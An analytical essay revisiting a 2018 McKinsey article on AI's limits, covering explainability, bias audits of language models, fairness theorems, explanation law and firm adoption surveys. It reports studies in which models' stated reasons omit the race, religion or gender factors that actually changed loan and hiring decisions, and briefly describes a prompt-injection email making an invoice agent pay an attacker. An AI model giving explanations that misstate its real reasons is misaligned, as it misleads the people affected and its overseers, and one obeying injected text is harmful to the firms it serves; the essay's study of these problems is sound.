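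In a keyword search, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. A customer who reads only the answer would usually not see the hint acknowledged. These rates depend on the classification method, and three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions closer to those a bank makes. They had seven models from 2025 decide on simulated applications for jobs, loans and university places. An automated system wrote two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, and checked whether the decision changed. A factor counted as hidden if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the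 decision changed.

In one loan application, a sentence about religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model gave the applicant's high debts as its reason for rejecting one version, but approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. It did not mention religion either time. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

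Training a model to reason at length may not solve this. Arcuschin and colleagues compared one such model with a related model without that training and found the same number of hidden factors in both models' loan decisions. A firm can test whether a factor mattered the way LIME does, by changing it and seeing whether the decision changes.

### Inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find the reasons for a model's results inside the network. They record its activations, the numbers its units pass on, and look for patterns that correspond to concepts. For example, they can average the activations separately for texts about women and texts about men. The difference between the two averages is a direction that roughly represents gender, and researchers can measure how strongly it is present while the model reads a résumé.

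Finding single concepts in a model has proved much easier than explaining the model completely. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its main focus from full explanation to safety work that could bring results sooner, as Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these tools to help monitor its models in production, but does not yet trust them as the main safeguard.

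This progress helps developers more than it helps banks. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see the model's activations, and a rejected borrower needs an explanation of that particular decision in terms a layperson can check.

### A legal right to an explanation

In a footnote on regulation, Chui and colleagues mistakenly called the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) "proposed." EU lawmakers had adopted it in April 2016, and it began to apply in May 2018, four months after the article appeared. Since the 1970s, US law had required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons.

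The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but lawyers disagreed for years about what this required. The EU's Court of Justice gave an answer in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

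An additive model can easily meet this standard, and tests that alter the input may help with other models. Relying on a language model's explanation of its own output is riskier, because the court asked for the principles actually applied and the explanation may not match them.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in certain high-risk decisions, including many in hiring and credit. This right was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The right depends on those rules, so people probably cannot make much use of it before then.

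### Where bias comes from

Some bias comes from human choices about data. A court that wants to predict crime has to choose something it can count, usually arrests. But as Manyika pointed out, the police watch some neighbourhoods much more closely than others and so collect far more data there. A model may then wrongly rate the people who live there as more dangerous.

Uneven sampling can cause bias even when nobody has made a prejudiced choice. Chui described an American city that used a smartphone app to detect potholes from the shaking of cars. The app recorded more potholes in affluent areas only because more people there owned smartphones. He also cited Joy Buolamwini, a Black researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who found that face recognition worked less well for people like her than for the field's paler, mostly male researchers. More representative data can reduce such errors.

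More data of the same kind does not help when the past is a bad guide to the future. If a company has rarely promoted women, a model trained on its records may learn to recommend men, even if the records are complete and the company now wants to change. Similarly, the asthma patients' low death rate would have lasted only as long as hospitals kept treating them as emergencies.

A firm that trained its own model in 2018 could at least inspect the training examples. A firm that rents a language model doesn't choose the pretraining text and can rarely examine it, so it mostly has to look for bias in the model's decisions.

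### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

The McKinsey article cites *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) for its remark about uneven data collection. But the paper's theorem is about a different, deeper problem that remains even with perfect data.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants. If all were released, 50 people in group A and 32 in group B would be arrested again. A model gives everyone a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores are calibrated, meaning that in both groups, 80 percent of those who score 0.8 and 20 percent of those who score 0.2 would be arrested again. The court detains everyone with a score of 0.8.

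| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8 | 50 people, 40 of them arrested again | 20 people, 16 of them arrested again |
| Score of 0.2 | 50 people, 10 of them arrested again | 80 people, 16 of them arrested again |
| False alarms | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (about 6%) |
| Missed cases | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

A score means the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is more than three times as likely to go to jail as a harmless person in group B. The court could equalize the false alarm rates by also detaining about 12 people from group B with a score of 0.2. But it would then release people from group A with the same score, and the rates of missed cases would still be unequal, at 20 and 42.5 percent.

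The theorem itself concerns average scores instead of error rates. Let p be the share of a group who would be arrested again, y their average score and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = (1 − y) · p/(1 − p)

Fairness in the second sense requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. So fairness in both senses is possible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same p. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that predictions can come close to fairness in both senses only if they come close to meeting one of these conditions.

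A dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, had already followed this pattern. Journalists at ProPublica, whose work the McKinsey article also cites, found that the tool was more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants than white defendants as high-risk. Its defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

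The theorem is a better reason to call bias "a different kind of challenge" than the one Chui, Manyika and Miremadi gave. They stressed how hard bias is to recognize. Better tools and more knowledge could make that easier, but no tool can remove the conflict between the two definitions, so someone has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. More accurate predictions can reduce the conflict. Human judges face the same conflict, because the proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

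### Audits of hiring and lending

In the podcast, Manyika also called algorithms "in some ways, a big improvement on human biases", because people who read CVs may fix on some attributes and ignore others. In a 2003 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious résumés and found that American employers responded more often to applicants with white-sounding names.

Recent audits of language models have found a bias in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with names changed to suggest a different race or gender, and told them not to discriminate. The models treated the groups almost equally in a simple test. But when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage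 points. The differences consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even after the researchers removed all wording about diversity from the description. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then used interpretability to reduce the bias in four models with downloadable weights. They found the directions for race and gender in the activations and moved every activation v to a neutral midpoint along each of them:

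v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction, v·u measures how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The method reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points and lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It was more reliable than telling the models to be fair, but a firm needs access to the model's internals to use it.

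Arcuschin and colleagues found bias in the same direction in their later audit. All 22 of the hidden gender effects they detected favoured women, and all 21 of the effects for race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most of these effects were between two and six percentage points. Two of Google's Gemma models also approved more loans for applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English. The applications were partly artificial and the hiring test covered only software engineering, so the figures may not carry over to other jobs.

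Manyika was right that a model doesn't have to copy the prejudices of human recruiters, but these models still treated equally qualified people differently. Many employers also use the same few models, so an applicant may face the same bias at several of them.

A lawsuit in California may help to settle who is responsible for such bias. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used it. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024 a federal judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, even though it does not hire the applicants. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, but did not decide whether the software had discriminated. The group could be very large, since Workday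 told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

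## The advice to firms, and what has held firms back since

Although Chui and colleagues thought solutions to these limitations might be years away, they urged executives to start at once. They gave four pieces of advice and warned against waiting for competitors to go first.

### Four pieces of advice

The first piece of advice was to "get calibrated, and keep up". Most executives didn't need to know how a convolutional network differs from a recurrent one, but they did need to know what current tools could do and which advances were close. The partners suggested asking the firm's own data scientists, talking to AI pioneers, going to a conference or two and following the AI Index, a tracking project based at Stanford. In 2018, executives had to rely largely on what experts said about a system. Today anyone can give a language model a real piece of work and check the result, though few executives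 spend long on it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

Firms also needed a strategy for how to pool data from separate systems, where to get missing data, how to label data and who would govern its use. Even techniques designed to need less data needed some. Labelling now matters less to firms that rent a model, but pooling and governance matter at least as much. A language model can explain a late delivery only if it can access the order, warehouse and carrier records, and somebody has to decide which staff may see the answer.

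"Think laterally" meant reusing a solution in more than one part of the company. A firm that could predict when its warehouse equipment would fail, for example, should ask whether the same method would work for its consumer products. Transfer learning was still new, so this depended on business units telling each other what they had built. General models have made the technical part of reuse much easier, but AI still spreads slowly inside companies. In the winter of 2025–26, 57 percent of US firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper.

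The boldest advice was to "be a trailblazer" and solve an important problem with a technique on the verge of a breakthrough. The hard part was choosing the technique, and a company that chose generative adversarial networks or automated model design would have picked a method that other approaches have since largely overtaken. Probably the best tip for most firms came in the same paragraph, where Chui and colleagues told them to watch for ready-made models for speech, vision and other standard tasks, which developers were starting to offer as open source or over the internet.

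### The case against waiting

A fast follower lets competitors make the expensive mistakes and then copies what worked. Chui, Manyika and Miremadi thought this would fail with AI because it is "very difficult to leapfrog from a standing start". A firm that doesn't understand the tools cannot judge which of its competitors' successes it could repeat, and the technology keeps advancing while the firm learns. The leading sectors also planned to invest more, which would widen their lead.

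In September 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute quantified this argument with a simulation of the world economy up to 2030. The simulation used a survey of about 1,600 executives, another of more than 3,000 companies, and estimates of how fast firms adopt AI. According to a summary in Harvard Business Review, *How competition is driving AI's rapid adoption*, about 70 percent of companies might use some AI by 2030, up from 33 percent, and AI might add $13 trillion to world output.

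The simulation divides companies into front-runners, followers and laggards. Front-runners spend more on AI than they earn from it for the first five to seven years. By 2030 the fastest of them more than double their operating cash flow, which is growth of about 6 percent a year. Followers gain much less. Laggards lose around 20 percent of their cash flow as their market share shrinks, and because the loss comes late, they may wrongly believe "that time is on their side".

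These results depend on the assumption that early adopters take market share and keep it. Followers benefit from some spillovers, but the published account has no scenario in which an outside supplier suddenly starts renting a similar capability to everyone.

The researchers also estimated that pressure from competitors influenced firms' decisions to adopt AI about ten times as strongly as expected profit did. If companies adopt AI mainly because others do, widespread adoption is weak evidence that it is profitable. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains when executives fear falling behind. Its warning could still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

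### What a firm gained by waiting

Suppose one factory spent $1 million in 2018 on labels and a network that detects defects, and saved $120,000 a year. A competitor waited until 2024, set up a rented general model for $100,000, and then saved the same amount each year. The first factory paid $900,000 more and had six extra years of savings, worth $720,000. Ignoring interest, the first factory is $180,000 behind its competitor unless it gained at least that much in other ways.

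The factory probably did gain something, since it can use its labelled photographs to test a rented model, its staff know how such systems fail, and it may have reorganized inspection around the network's results. But the network itself and the skill of training it have lost much of their value. Early investors were also unlucky in their timing. On the simulation's schedule, the cash flow of a front-runner that started in 2018 would have turned positive between 2023 and 2025, just as its competitors could begin renting language models.

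The warning therefore suited some firms better than others. A retailer with years of purchase records could profit from a prediction model in 2018, and such models are still useful. An insurer that mainly wanted a machine to read claims letters would have done better to tidy its records and wait.

The independent evidence doesn't settle the matter. The Census Bureau paper reports a robust positive correlation between a firm's commercial performance and how broadly it uses AI, but successful firms can also afford more AI. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at more productive firms and at younger ones. The higher use at younger firms doesn't fit easily with the fast-follower warning, since they have had less time to build up experience. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently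 match what later happened in their industries. None of this work, as described, follows the same companies from 2018 onwards and compares those that started early with those that waited.

### How many firms use AI

McKinsey has surveyed the use of AI since 2017. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), including Chui, questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Of these, 89 percent said their organizations use AI, compared with 47 percent in 2018. Part of the rise comes from a looser definition. In 2018 a company counted as using AI only if it had built AI into a process or product, whereas now regular use in one business function is enough.

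Other counts are far lower. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share that did rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early autumn 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure matches an index built from payments handled by the financial company Ramp. The index covers only the businesses in Ramp's own sample, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*.

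| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | People in 97 countries, 36% of them at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, through senior executives | Active use | 69% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
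| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | US businesses of all sizes | Use in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |

Company size explains much of the difference. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six recent rounds of the Census survey and found that about 41 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, but only 21 percent of those with five to nine. Most businesses are small, so a count that weights every firm equally mostly reflects small firms.

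The Census figures are also not directly comparable over time, because the Bureau has changed the question. Until November 2025 it covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of the largest firms answered yes. The Bureau then widened it to all business functions, and by February 2026 about 30 percent answered yes. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again, and businesses now have to say whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI".

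Adoption reached the simulation's 2030 forecast of 70 percent years early in some surveys but is still far below it in others.

### Wide use and little profit

Only 37 percent of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with any operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, although 80 percent said it made them personally more productive. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The same executives predicted that it would raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three.

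Such predictions have often been too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had.

About 6 percent of respondents, 92 people, attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Tinkoff and colleagues call their organizations high performers. Nearly three-quarters of these organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. Respondents at high performers were also twice as likely as other respondents to say that senior leaders were committed to AI.

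A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, since even with 92 respondents the margin of error on the higher figure is only about nine percentage points. Redesign may help a great deal, but most organizations that tried it had not reached the top group. Roughly 68 high performers and 357 other respondents reported a redesign, so about 16 percent of those who redesigned their work were high performers, compared with about 2 percent of those who had not.

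The survey also cannot show that redesign caused the profit. A company that has had a good year has money for both AI and reorganization, and a manager who led an expensive redesign has a motive to credit AI with the results. Respondents judged for themselves how much profit came from AI, and nobody checked their answers against company accounts. Better evidence would come from following the same firms before and after a redesign, alongside similar firms that changed nothing. McKinsey also has a commercial interest, because redesigning work is one of the services it sells, though to its credit it published the flat profit figure.

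### Errors, attacks and running costs

The obstacles that firms name today overlap only partly with the 2018 list. For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 74 percent considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72 percent said the same of cybersecurity. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk as the main barrier to wider use of agents, AI systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. The 2018 article has no heading for either inaccuracy or security.

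Inaccuracy is a bigger problem with language models partly because of what they produce. A network that sorts machine parts can only output "sound" or "faulty", and the factory can measure how often it is wrong. An inspection report written by a language model can contain a made-up part number or a safety standard that doesn't exist, stated as confidently as the rest. The chance of an error also grows with the number of statements. If each of 20 statements in a report has a 98 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole report has only a 67 percent chance of being free of errors (0.98²⁰).

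McKinsey warns of agents "doing the wrong thing" as well as saying it, for example by misusing a tool. Agents also create new openings for attackers. An agent that handles invoices reads both its instructions and suppliers' emails as text, so an email that contains the sentence "pay this account first" may work as a command and send money to an attacker.

Chui, Manyika and Miremadi could hardly have anticipated that AI would invent citations or that attackers would hijack AI agents, because firms could not yet buy the systems that have these problems. But the paper could have warned that attackers can deliberately deceive a neural network, since researchers had already tricked one into classifying a turtle as a rifle.

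The article also leaves out running costs and treats data and training as the main expenses. Once a firm had trained a small image network, processing each photograph cost almost nothing, but suppliers of language models usually charge by the token. One in five respondents to McKinsey's main 2026 survey said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. Chui commented that AI had turned out not to be "too cheap to meter" for agents that write software and for complex reasoning. Prices per token have fallen, but the number of tokens used has grown faster. For example, if the price falls by 80 percent and an agent uses 20 times as many tokens as a chatbot did, the bill is four times as high.

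High performers reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as other respondents, so a high bill can also be a sign that a firm has found a use worth paying for.

### The last mile

Chui and colleagues named three organizational constraints in one sentence near the start of their article: cultural barriers, a shortage of people who could build AI applications, and the "last mile" of fitting AI into products and processes.

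The shortage of builders has eased. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organization had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Firms now lack other skills. In the trust survey, nearly 60 percent of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI practices, up from about 50 percent a year earlier.

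Culture is harder to measure, but staff are more likely than executives to report strain from AI. Among middle managers and employees without managerial duties, 47 percent reported at least one strain, such as stress or too much AI output to deal with, compared with 31 percent of executives and senior managers.

The last mile may explain why personal productivity has so rarely turned into profit. Suppose AI lets an inspector write a defect report in ten minutes instead of thirty. If the report waits two weeks for a manager's signature, the factory gets its refund from the supplier no sooner. The firm profits only if someone finds a use for the twenty minutes saved or shortens the wait. Tara Balakrishnan, a co-author of the 2026 survey, wrote that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

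The 2018 article should have given these constraints their own heading. The partners chose to write about technical limits, but someone who read only their article would have expected most of the difficulty to end once a model worked. People at McKinsey already knew that new technologies could take decades to raise productivity. The Harvard Business Review article on the simulation describes how electricity took more than 30 years to spread and make possible the new factory designs that greatly raised productivity.
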